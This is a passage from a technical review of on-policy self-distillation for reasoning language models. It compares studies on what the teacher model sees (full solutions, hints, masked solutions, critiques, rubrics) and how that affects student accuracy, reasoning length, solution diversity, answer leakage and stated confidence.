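The damage depends on how long the student may think. When Kaur and colleagues cut off test responses at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they matched the originals or fell behind. Averaged over the five models, responses at the longest limit were about 0.8 times as long as before training. A developer who tested only at the shorter limits would probably conclude that OPSD had worked.

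A teacher shown only the final answer caused less damage than one shown the full solution. It also shortened responses less and gave smaller gains at short limits.

Models that don't think at length fared better. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, two ordinary instruction-following models each gained 0.6 points from OPSD. Of the two corresponding thinking models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode that can be turned off. When Qwen3-4B was trained with thinking off and tested on the competition problems with it on, it scored 59.0%, almost exactly its original average, compared with 53.2% when it was trained with thinking on.

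### Fewer expressions of doubt

Kaur and colleagues suspect that the informed teacher discourages the student from reconsidering. They call a position a fork if the probability of the teacher's most likely next token is below 0.25, and a lock if that probability is above 0.65. On text from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher had the full solution, and the median share of locks rose from about 69% to 77%. On text from an instruction-following model of the same size, both shares barely changed.

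They also scored the same student text with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one response that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher with the solution gave "wait" less than 1% of the probability the student had given it, and favoured words that continued without reconsidering. In another response, which ended in the right answer, it also gave "but" and "Maybe" lower probability. The teacher without the solution tended to support such words. These are chosen examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

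The students' behaviour after training is consistent with this. The 1.7-billion-parameter model originally wrote "wait" 3.85 times per thousand tokens. After training with the larger teacher, the rate was almost unchanged at 3.79 when the teacher did not see the reference solution, but fell to 2.54 when it did.

Kaur and colleagues compared 7,200 pairs of responses from the five OPSD-trained models, with each pair answering the same problem before and after training. The rate per thousand tokens of verification words, such as "check", fell by 17%. The rates of hedging words, such as "maybe", and backtracking words, such as "wait", fell by only 4% and 2%. Each response lost about 49 of these words, mostly because it was shorter.

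The imitation gap would produce this kind of loss, since the marginal teacher has less need to check its work. But the changes in wording are modest, and Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that these changes cause the fall in accuracy.

Shorter responses can't be the whole explanation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 thinking models with thinking teachers that had the full solution. Averaged over three model sizes, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, but responses became 18% longer. Their training responses were 1,024 tokens long, shorter than Kaur and colleagues', and they capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. Zhao and colleagues had introduced that cap to stop words like "wait" from dominating the update, so it may have protected those words here.

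The best evidence that the teacher's habits do harm comes from *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the reference solution in the teacher's prompt but altered the teacher's internal activations as it scored. One adjustment made the teacher less likely to cite a reference, and the other made it more likely to reconsider at uncertain steps. Students trained on the adjusted scores cited hidden references and reconsidered their work at about the same rates as the untrained model. They also did better on AIME and HMMT problems than students of the unadjusted teacher. Because the teacher still had the solution, this favours the view that overt references come from how the teacher behaves when it has one.

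### A preference for the solution in the prompt

Most problems have several correct solutions, but the teacher's prompt usually contains only one. For example, you can compute 12 × 15 by adding 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, or by adding 10 × 15 and 2 × 15. If the prompt contains the second solution and the student begins "12 × 10 = 120", the teacher may give that step a low probability even though it is correct.

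*Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar et al., 2026) uses a bias score that compares the teacher's support for the solution in its prompt with its support for a different correct solution. A teacher that responded only to correctness would support both about equally. A large difference means the student loses credit for a valid method because the teacher was shown a different one.

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) makes a similar comparison for single tokens. The researchers keep the problem, the student's text and the teacher's weights fixed, replace one valid solution with another, and measure how much the teacher's next-token probabilities change. Since both solutions are correct, any change is due to the choice of solution. The researchers found that this choice alone can change what the teacher trains the student to write.

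Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a teacher given the reference solution pushed the student to change every token, even in steps that were already right. Students scored 5.3 points higher when the teacher was given a critique that followed their own steps instead. If the reference solution uses a different derivation, its wording and order differ from the student's from the first line, so the predictions of a teacher that favors it will differ from the student's text almost everywhere.

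Such a preference can also make a student's solutions more alike. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies teachers whose prompts contain one of the model's own correct attempts, as in SDPO. Common solutions appear in the teacher's prompt more often than rare ones, and each leads the teacher to score similar solutions higher. The paper shows that the optimal student can therefore widen the gap in probability between two equally correct solutions.

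To get an idea of the size of this effect, suppose A and B in the earlier example are now two correct methods that the model uses 70% and 30% of the time, and the teacher gives 99% probability to whichever method is in its prompt. With reverse KL, the best student uses A 86% of the time. If that student's attempts then supply the teacher's next examples, another round raises A to 97%. Ideal reinforcement learning, which rewards both methods equally, would leave the ratio at 70 to 30.

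In experiments on path-finding in graphs and on science questions, the self-distilled models on average matched or exceeded the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. But their solutions were much less varied, and the models failed in new settings that needed several strategies.

### Solutions to the wrong problem

The usual explanation for OPSD's gains is that the teacher knows the solution to the student's problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem. The teacher's prompt stated that the example was neither a solution nor a hint to the student's problem. The student's prompt, the frozen teacher and the loss were the same as in ordinary OPSD. The table gives average accuracy over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, with 48 attempts per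 problem.

| Model | Before training | Teacher has the right solution | Teacher has another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The wrong solution did at least as well at every size and ten points better at the largest. Ichihara and colleagues then varied the teacher's prompt for the four-billion-parameter model, with thinking turned off for both teacher and student.

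| What the teacher has besides the student's problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The final answer only | 15.3% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One fixed algebra problem with a correct solution | 28.5% |
| The same problem with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
| The sum 1 + 1, solved correctly | 4.3% |
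| Physics problems with solutions | 15.9% |

Showing the teacher only the correct answer left the student below its starting accuracy of 18.7%, while showing it a faulty solution to an unrelated problem raised accuracy by eleven points. This suggests that the answer contributes little to OPSD's success and that a substantive worked solution matters much more. The solution's mathematical topic may not matter much, since geometry examples worked about as well as algebra ones when students trained and tested on algebra.

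A worked solution may help partly by supplying a pattern for finishing a response. A response that never ends scores zero, however good its reasoning. Students whose teacher saw "1 + 1" wrote about 19,000 tokens per response, compared with about 6,400 for students whose teacher saw the fixed algebra solution. In the physics condition, many of the students' responses repeated themselves without ending, and the students less often put the answer in the required format.

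The row with no added information is odd because a teacher with the same weights, mode and problem as the student should have almost nothing to teach, yet the student collapsed to 0.8%. Some other feature of the setup, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt, must have harmed the student's performance. If it did the same in the answer-only run, the answer recovered most of the loss, and 15.3% understates its value.

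Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern with different training data. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 10,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. The model averaged 35.6% across MATH-500 and three competitions before training. After training, it averaged 59.5% when the teacher had the correct solution and 67.6% when the teacher had a solution to a different problem. When the teacher had thinking on, students reached 59.4% with the correct solution and 60.3% with no solution. On a science dataset, OPSD with the correct solution raised the average from 52.8% by less than a percentage point.

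Their loss makes the large mathematics gains hard to interpret. With the non-thinking teacher, they capped each vocabulary entry's contribution at one ten-millionth. Hossain and colleagues proved that a capped entry loses the teacher's upward pull, so a cap this low should leave almost none of it. The student was then hardly imitating the words the teacher preferred, and the jump from 35.6% to 67.6% may be due more to the capped loss than to either kind of solution.

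Shrestha and Tessier also tried to trace where the student's changes came from. With $T$ for the teacher's probabilities, $N$ for the same teacher's probabilities without the solution, and $S$ for the student's, they split the difference in log-probabilities into two parts:

$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S)$$

The first part is the effect of the solution, and the second is what the teacher would have taught without it. The students' changes aligned more closely with the model's own thinking mode than with the effect of the solution. But much of the alignment with both remained when the researchers repeated the comparison using prompts from other problems. A student can therefore appear to have learned from a solution unrelated to its problem.

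Thinking mode is a serious confounder in this field. A Qwen3 model is much better at math with thinking on than with thinking off, so a thinking teacher can teach a non-thinking student a lot without seeing any solution. Li and colleagues paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, then tested the student with thinking on. Averaged over three model sizes, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the full solution in the teacher's prompt and to 55.4% without it, so about 70% of the small gain was achieved without the solution. When teacher and student were both in non-thinking mode, accuracy fell slightly, from 15.8% to 15.2%. Ichihara and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter runs have the same mismatch, taken from the original OPSD recipe, but their runs with larger models don't.

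Yang and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy with longer training to links between questions and their solutions that build up in the student's weights. But Ichihara and colleagues found that students also got worse with longer training when the teacher was shown solutions to other problems. Those students had no matching solutions to memorise, so at least some of the decline must have another cause.

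Swapped solutions don't always do so well. In the earlier experiment that replaced gold answers with the model's most common answer, a solution to the wrong problem gave only about a third of the full gain. Both studies in which a swapped solution matched or beat the right one used only Qwen3 models and relied heavily on competitions with 30 problems each. Ichihara and colleagues also trained each student only once, so their margins of error cover repeated attempts by the same student but not differences between training runs. The right solution seems unnecessary for some of OPSD's gains, but the evidence that a wrong one is better is much weaker.

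### Finishing a solution and scoring one

Hossain and colleagues' results with interrupted responses seem to show the opposite. With the correct solution, their smaller model could rescue 77% of failed attempts, up from 37%, while an unrelated solution did not help.

But in that test the informed model writes the rest of the response, so it can abandon the student's reasoning, follow the solution in its prompt and copy the result. In training, it only scores what the student wrote.

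Suppose a student writes, "Adding 3 four times gives 13, so the answer is". A teacher with the gold answer can finish the sentence with 12, which counts as a rescue. For training, the most useful score is the one at "13", where the student made the mistake. But because the teacher knows the answer, it also favours 12 after "the answer is", and that score trains the student to state an answer that contradicts its own calculation.

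Nguyen and colleagues found that the teacher's token scores on AIME problems ranked responses no better than chance, while a separate judge model with the same inputs picked the better response about 94% of the time. The judge may have been a more capable model, but the inputs clearly contained enough information to tell better responses from worse ones. Without the comparison to a misleading explanation, the teacher marked down the student's tokens on average in both correct and incorrect responses.

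One reason may be that finding a mistake requires reasoning. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research in which models needed to write out their reasoning to locate an error. A teacher that only scores text cannot do this, so it must recognise the mistake in the single pass that produces its probabilities.

In *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, the token where an SDPO teacher and its student disagreed most was the main cause of failure in at most 8.9% of cases. When the teacher wrote the rest of the response from that point, it reached a correct solution 13.3% of the time. When the researchers inserted only the teacher's preferred token and let the student continue, 9.9% of attempts succeeded. A single token can thus improve the student's direction even when it doesn't correct the actual mistake. A few tokens also make up much of the total signal. In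 *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the gap between teacher and student.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested both abilities in Qwen3 models of three sizes. Worked solutions made the teacher better at solving problems and at recovering from a student's errors. They didn't reliably make it better at recognising errors or make its token scores more sensitive to correctness. The trained students didn't consistently get better at recovering from their own mistakes. A modified form of OPSD preserved accuracy better, so the researchers don't conclude that putting solutions in the teacher's prompt is useless.

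The marginal teacher helps explain how the rescue and swapped-solution results can both hold. Averaging over possible solutions largely cancels the details specific to one solution but keeps the habits that any worked solution brings out, such as a concise style, steady progress toward an answer and a proper ending. A solution to another problem can bring out the same habits, so it can train the student nearly as well, even though it doesn't help finish the student's problem.

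Swapping in an unrelated solution removes the gold answer, but the bad habits would survive in the same way if any worked solution makes the teacher less likely to check or more likely to cite a reference. Counting overt references and words of doubt in the output of students trained on swapped solutions would test this directly.

A developer choosing what to put in the teacher's prompt therefore can't rely on how well the teacher then solves the problem. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares 16 kinds of privileged information for three student models on three sets of agent tasks. How much the information improved the teacher's own success did not reliably predict how well the student did after training. A better predictor was whether the teacher's disagreement with the student was concentrated on the steps where the student had gone wrong.

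## Experiments that show the teacher only part of the solution

If a full solution in the teacher's prompt does harm, an obvious remedy is to delete the answer from it. A training problem in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* shows why this may achieve little. It gives $p = 2^{3009}$, $q = 3^{2006}$ and $r = 5^{1003}$ and asks for their order. Since 3009 is 3 × 1003 and 2006 is 2 × 1003, the reference solution begins by rewriting the numbers:

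$$p = 8^{1003},\qquad q = 9^{1003},\qquad r = 5^{1003}$$

The solution ends with the answer, $r < p < q$. Removing that line wouldn't hide the answer, because the equations still determine it and the only step left is to compare 5, 8 and 9. Showing only the first half of the solution wouldn't hide it either, because the equations are in the first step.

A method hint such as "rewrite the three numbers with the same exponent" gives away much less. It works equally well for $3^{3009}$, $2^{2006}$ and $5^{1003}$. These become $27^{1003}$, $4^{1003}$ and $5^{1003}$, so their order is $q < r < p$. Because the hint fits problems with different answers, the teacher still has to do the arithmetic.

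But some methods give away the answer. Suppose the question is whether $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every positive whole number $n$, and the hint is to look for a counterexample. The hint contains no calculation, but it implies that the answer is no.

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* tests fairly directly the effect of removing the answer. The researchers turned each reference solution into a graph of intermediate results, with an arrow from each result to those that depend on it, and left out the final answer. Students solved 62.2% of the problems in three competitions within eight attempts, both when their teacher had the whole graph and when it had the ordinary solution, including the answer.

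The output of teachers with a graph also contained open references to it. Where disagreement between teacher and student was strong, the researchers had the teacher continue the student's text for up to 16 tokens. They counted 507 explicit references to the hidden graph and only 64 recognisable attempts to correct something.

The students' score rose to 68.9%, or six more problems out of ninety, when the graph was cut to fit their progress. For each response, the student's own model judged which intermediate results the response had established, and the teacher saw only those results and the ones that followed directly from them. The improvement could be because the teacher had less of the solution to reveal, or because what it saw was closer to what the student was writing.

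### How often a hint determines the answer

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* compares five kinds of teacher context, from a full solution to the final answer alone. The three in between are hints written by a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which was given each of 29,434 problems with its solution. The first hint gave only the problem's category, which for the problem about powers was "ordering of exponential terms with different bases and exponents". The second gave a general way of looking at the problem, in this case putting the terms into a common form. The third named a strategy, in this case the rule for a power of a power and a common exponent.

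The instructions prohibited stating the final answer in any of the three hints, and a text search found it in none of them. The researchers then audited the hints for 1,200 problems, looking for answer-equivalent leakage, in which a hint determines the answer without stating it. They repeated the audit on hints written by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

| Hint | Determines the answer, large writer | Determines the answer, small writer |
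|---|---|---|
| Named strategy | 17 of 1,200 (1.4%) | 50 of 1,200 (4.2%) |
| General framing | 4 of 1,200 (0.3%) | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) |
| Problem category | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 2 of 1,200 (0.2%) |

None of these hints copied the answer, so a filter that searches for the answer would have passed all 105 that leaked it. If the 1.4% rate holds for the whole training set, about 400 of the large writer's strategy hints determine the answer.

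The true rates could well be higher. The large writer also judged the hints, including its own. It judged each hint under two differently worded prompts, then settled disagreements in a third pass. The two prompts gave the same verdict on 98% of its own strategy hints, but most of those hints had nothing suspicious in them. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The definition of leakage is also narrow. It excludes hints that rule out three of five options and hints that suggest a useful method, so the advice to look for a counterexample might not be counted.

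### What students learned from the hints

The researchers trained a separate student with each kind of context, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. The scores below are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT. The score for each competition comes from the best of eight checkpoints, which inflates the results of every trained student.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
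|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Problem category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The differences between contexts are small. The researchers repeated the runs for the full solution, the framing and the category with three random seeds. Averaged over all checkpoints, the framing and the category both beat the full solution, by about 1 point with the four-billion-parameter student and by 0.5 to 0.6 points with the largest student. With the smallest student, the full solution was slightly better.

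Answer leakage doesn't explain this ranking. The final answer alone reveals the answer completely, yet it worked as well as the full solution for the two larger students. Robert and Qader class the bare answer as harmful or inert, which doesn't fit these results. Strategy hints leaked the answer most often of the three kinds but produced the best 8B student. The small writer's hints leaked more than the large writer's, but the small writer's best hints still beat the full solution for both larger students. The 4B student scored 63.9% when the teacher saw the first tenth of the solution plus the answer, slightly higher than with the full solution.

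Of the contexts, only the full solution contains a complete derivation. A short hint shows the teacher less of a particular route to favour. This seems to explain the small gains better than leakage does.

The teacher could have worked out nearly all of the category hint from the question, yet students trained with it gained between 4 and 8 points. Most of that gain probably has little to do with privileged information. The teacher scored responses in thinking mode, while the students wrote them with thinking off, and this mismatch can produce gains without any solution. The teacher's prompt also encouraged it to explore different approaches and backtrack. A developer could therefore remove almost the whole solution in this setup with little loss in performance, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much a hint helps when the model needs one.

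On harder problems, seeing more of the solution helps the teacher. In a preliminary test in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, giving a model a solution plan raised its success rate within eight attempts from 76.4% to 99.4%. But a student trained by a teacher with such plans scored 56% on the 2025 AIME, down from 66%. Breaking the problem into subproblems helped the teacher about as much, and the student trained by that teacher scored 63%.

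### The first half of the solution as an anchor

Anchored Residual On-Policy Distillation (AR-OPD), the method in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, combines a teacher that sees part of the solution with one that sees all of it. The partial teacher gets the first half of the reference solution, with the final answer removed. For programming problems, the developer also removes all code before cutting the explanation in half. Both teachers score the same student-written prefix, and the training target is

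$$\log q_\lambda(v) = \log q_{\text{part}}(v) + \lambda\,\big(\log q_{\text{full}}(v) - \log q_{\text{part}}(v)\big) - C$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The partial teacher's prediction is the anchor. The term in brackets, called the residual, is the change that the rest of the solution makes to it. With $\lambda = 0$ the student learns only from the partial teacher, and with $\lambda = 1$ only from the full one.

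Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the partial teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.2 while the full teacher gives it 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the target probability is 0.68. The residual therefore reintroduces the answer's influence, which is reduced but still large.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and covered mathematics, code, science and medicine.

| Test | Before training | First half only | Full solution | AR-OPD |
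|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.8% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Average of seven tests | 58.2% | 65.2% | 67.9% | 70.3% |

Hiding the second half of the solution from the teacher made the student worse on average. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the teacher that saw only the first half produced no improvement. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a restriction that deprives the student of something useful.

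The teacher shown only the first half of the solution was almost as good as the full teacher at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect response, the full teacher added more log-probability to the correct one about 78% of the time, compared with 77% for the partial teacher. A teacher's ability to tell good responses from bad ones therefore didn't predict how much its student would learn.

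AR-OPD's advantage in mathematics is less certain than the table suggests, because its two scores come from different values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the student scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 55.0% on AMC. With $\lambda = 0.6$, it scored 57.5% on AMC but 71.6% on MATH-500. Neither setting clearly beats the full solution on both tests, and a difference of 2.5 points on AMC is a single problem.

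The paper also counts responses with signs of leakage (overt references or unearned certainty). Out of 5,000 responses at the end of training, it found 18 with AR-OPD and 23 with the full solution, a gap that could easily be chance. Averaged over 21 checkpoints, the counts were 7.5 and 13.0, which is better evidence of a reduction, though checkpoints from one run are not independent. With either method, fewer than one response in 200 showed these signs, so these responses alone can't account for an accuracy gain of more than two points.

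### Averaging teachers with different parts hidden

*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) hides pieces throughout the solution instead of its end. Its method, Multi-mask Selective Self-Distillation, splits the solution into short spans at punctuation marks and replaces each with a mask marker with probability 0.3. It makes eight masked versions, has the teacher score the student's response with each, and averages the eight predictions.

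Averaging the teacher's predictions over the eight masked versions approximates the marginal teacher, but only over the masks. Forward KL decomposes as before, with the choice of mask in place of the privileged information, so averaging removes the part of the prediction that depends on which spans are visible. Because all eight versions come from one solution, whatever most of them support stays in the target, including the answer.

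This method hardly hides the answer. If the answer appears in one span, the probability that all eight versions hide it is $0.3^8$, or about 1 in 15,000. The method also moves the masking rates of influential spans towards one half, but even at that rate, the probability is only 1 in 256. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 when the answer is visible and 0.5 when it isn't. With a masking rate of 0.3, the average is about 0.84, so the teacher's prediction is less certain but still strongly influenced by the answer.

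Each position in the student's response also gets a weight based on how reliable the averaged correction is. Apart from a tiny constant, it is

$$w = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{S + \lambda B}{S + V}\right\}$$

$S$ is the squared distance between the student's prediction and the average teacher's, and $V$ is the expected squared error from using only eight masks. If the two are equal and $B$ is zero, training applies half the correction. $B$ is positive where the student and a teacher with the full solution depart from the average in the same direction, and it strengthens corrections that move the student away from a preference it shares with the full solution. (Here $\lambda$ is 0.5, and negative values of $B$ count as zero.)

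Across three sizes of Qwen3 and one OLMo model, students of masked teachers averaged 4.3 to 5.2 points more on AIME and HMMT problems than students trained with standard OPSD. The 8B student's score on GPQA science questions fell from 57.7% to 54.8% with standard OPSD but rose to 58.3% with a masked teacher. Standard OPSD also steadily reduced students' use of words such as "wait" and "perhaps". With masked teachers, the use of these words fell slightly at first and then partly recovered.

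Liu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that averaging matters more than hiding. A single random mask barely changed the teacher's bias towards the solution in its prompt. Averaging several masked teachers substantially increased support for a different correct solution. They also removed parts of the method with the 4B student on the 2025 AIME:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OPSD with the full solution | 68.3% |
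| Average of masked teachers | 70.8% |
| Average, with reliability weights | 72.2% |
| Average, with adjusted masking rates | 72.8% |
| Average, with both | 73.9% |

Averaging accounts for less than half of the total gain, and the rest comes from choosing which spans to mask and which corrections to trust. Adding the full-solution teacher to the average as a ninth view lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 72.5%. That is five fewer correct attempts out of 360, though a similar drop occurred with OLMo.

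Researchers could measure the effect of masking itself by averaging eight teachers that all have the complete solution but differently worded prompts. To measure the effect of the answer, they could mask it, and every equation that determines it, in all eight versions.

### Agreement between different views

*AVSD* (2026) also combines several teachers, but gives each one different information. For mathematics, one teacher has the full solution, one has its first steps and one has only the final answer. For code, one has a reference program, one has a hint about the algorithm and one has the results of running the student's program on tests.

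The method, Adaptive-View Self-Distillation, takes a geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities as their consensus, so a token needs some support from every teacher. It also takes an ordinary average, for which strong support from one teacher is enough. The gap between the two, measured in log-probability, represents support that comes from only some views. A gate controls how much of this gap is added to the consensus. It opens when the teachers agree on whether the student's probability for the token should rise or fall, and closes when they conflict or when the gap is large compared with the correction from the consensus alone. The added part can never reverse the direction of that correction.

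Agreement between views is meant to identify support that doesn't depend on hidden information, but two of the three mathematics teachers have the answer, so the method treats the answer as consensus. Suppose the student gives the answer token a probability of 0.2, the two teachers with the answer give it 0.99, and the teacher with only the first steps gives it 0.3. The geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities is 0.67 and the ordinary average is 0.76. All three teachers would raise the student's probability, so the gate lets most of the gap through, and the target before rescaling is about 0.75.

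On the three mathematics competitions, the 4B student averaged 62.9% with the full method and 60.7% when its only teacher had the full solution. For the 8B student, the averages were 64.0% and 60.8%. With the 4B student, the consensus alone scored 1.4 points below the full method, and the ordinary average scored 1.7 points below it. Both scores were still slightly higher than the single-teacher result, so combining views seems to help a little even without the gate.

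The paper also looks at the 20 tokens with the strongest training signal in each incorrect response. The single teacher encouraged 12.3% of these tokens, and the combined teacher encouraged 2.9%. This suggests that the combined teacher's feedback is better directed, but it doesn't measure leakage, since a teacher can discourage a wrong response because it was shown the answer.

### Critiques of the student's own attempt

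All the methods above start from a reference solution that someone wrote without seeing the student's work. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) instead gave the teacher a step-by-step critique of the student's response. Students trained this way scored 16.1 points higher than with GRPO. They also did better than with a reference solution, perhaps because a critique can leave correct steps alone.

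*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tests whether the teacher's predictions change in the right place, just after a response goes wrong. The researchers collected wrong responses to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and used other models to find the first incorrect sentence in each. They then measured how much more the teacher's context changed its predictions just after that sentence than after earlier, correct sentences. When the context was a reference solution, the difference for Qwen3-1.7B was between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations, depending on the task. When the context was a critique written by GPT-5.2, the difference was between +0.75 and +0.99.

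The critic had the same reference solution that the teacher had failed to use, but it could write out its search for the mistake. A critique quotes a step from the student and explains why it is wrong. The quotation mostly determined where the teacher reacted, and the explanation determined whether the teacher penalized the mistake.

These teachers also steered the student toward reconsidering. On the logic puzzles, among the tokens most affected by the critique, the teacher's first choice became a word such as "Wait" or "But" 23.9% of the time after an error and 7.7% of the time elsewhere. When the teacher was shown the reference solution instead, the rate was 4.9% both after an error and elsewhere.

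The training evidence is smaller and less clear. On puzzles larger than those used in training, GRPO scored 50.9%. Adding feedback from critiques raised this to 56.4%, and feedback from a reference solution raised it to 56.7%. Using both raised it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques. Critiques thus helped when combined with the reference solution, but were no better than it when used alone.

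Critiques don't withhold the answer, so withholding it can't explain their benefits. Each critic in this study had the reference solution, and some critiques state its result. For example, one problem asks for the residue of $\sin(1/z)$, which is the coefficient of $1/z$ in its series expansion. The correct answer is 1, but the student answered 0, reasoning that a function with no poles must have a residue of zero. GPT-5.2's critique corrects this mistake and adds that the residue is 1. In a logic puzzle, the student's own critique marks several mistaken steps as correct and then writes out the whole reference answer.

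The critique of the residue problem could have corrected the error without giving the answer, by explaining that a residue can exist without a pole and leaving the student to find the coefficient. In the logic puzzle, the mistake was to call one character a liar, so correcting it reveals part of the answer. Training one student on critiques that state results and another on critiques of the same errors that leave the results out would show how much of the benefit depends on revealing the answer.

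## Experiments that limit the answer-informed signal to some segments or tokens

A developer can also leave the teacher's prompt unchanged and discard part of the teacher's signal. The simplest way is to use a mask, which sets the loss to zero at chosen positions. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) used a mask to keep a student from learning to refer to a grading rubric it was never shown.

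The experiments used on-policy self-distillation to train models on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One question asks for the symptoms of thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, which causes attacks of muscle weakness in people with an overactive thyroid, and its rubric has 30 criteria. The teacher's prompt contains the rubric and an instruction to address the criteria "naturally without explicitly referencing them".

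To test whether a teacher would follow this instruction, they had two Qwen3 thinking models answer 4,000 medical questions with the rubrics in view. They then searched the reasoning for words such as "rubric" and "checklist" and for numbered criteria. The reasoning referred to the rubric in 70.2% of cases for the four-billion-parameter model and 73.0% for the eight-billion-parameter model, but almost never when the prompt contained no rubric. On the thyroid question, the smaller model planned its answer by going through the 30 criteria by number.

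### Masking the reasoning segment

Rezaei and colleagues therefore removed the whole reasoning segment, about 70% of the tokens, from the loss. The teacher may still give "criterion" a high probability somewhere in the reasoning, but no gradient comes from that position, so the student doesn't learn the word there.

The masked reasoning stays in the prefix when both models predict the final answer. This does little harm here because the student wrote the reasoning without the rubric. The 70% to 73% figures come from text that teachers wrote in a separate test, and that text never entered the student's training prefixes. If the student had been trained on it, masking the reasoning would not have prevented leakage through the shared prefix.

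The figures probably also overstate how strongly the teacher pushes a student towards such phrases. Once a teacher has written "criterion 1", "criterion 2" becomes very likely, but a student's reasoning usually doesn't contain the first mention that raises this probability.

The mask raised scores on held-out medical questions by two to four points. Only the experiment with the smaller model tests the mask against rubric leakage, because the larger model's teacher had a reference response in its prompt instead of the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues compared scores and response lengths but did not compare how often the trained students mentioned a rubric. The gain could have another cause, because Kaur and colleagues found that informed teachers can damage the reasoning of thinking models, and a mask over the reasoning would protect it whether or not the teacher mentioned a rubric.

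The final answer still gets the full rubric-informed signal. With the mask, the eight-billion-parameter student's score rose from 39.2% to 47.1%. GRPO, using a judge model to grade each answer against the rubric, reached 43.2%. Some of what the student learned must be good general advice, such as listing warning signs. But a teacher with the rubric can also favour a specific fact that the student doesn't know, and the student may learn to supply something similar.

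An audit of a Qwen2.5 model, which has no reasoning segment to mask, gives some support for this worry. After rubric-guided training, the model's answers contained an average of 26 checkable medical claims, up from 16, and the share that were false rose from 31% to 35%. But with GRPO, which has no informed teacher, the share rose to 45%, so a student can learn to make unsupported claims without one. A language model checked the claims from memory.

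### The confidence segment

Some models end each response with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". High confidence is reasonable for a teacher that has seen the correct answer, but may not be for a student that learns to copy it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with chemistry questions and tasks that require choosing the right software tool.

They used two methods, SDPO and SDFT (Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning). The teacher's prompt contained one of the student's own successful attempts for SDPO and a demonstration from the dataset for SDFT. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The rows marked "own success rate" use their remedy, which replaces the confidence target.

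| Task and training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 |
| Chemistry, SDFT with own success rate | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| Chemistry, SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 |
| Chemistry, SDPO with own success rate | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 |
| Tools, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 |
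| Tools, SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 |
| Tools, SDFT with own success rate | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 |
| Tools, SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | +31.1 |
| Tools, SDPO with own success rate | 70.9% | 65.2% | −5.7 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence rose with both methods, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller after training in every case. The same is true of the OLMo model they tested. These results don't quite support their claim that the informed teacher makes overconfidence worse.

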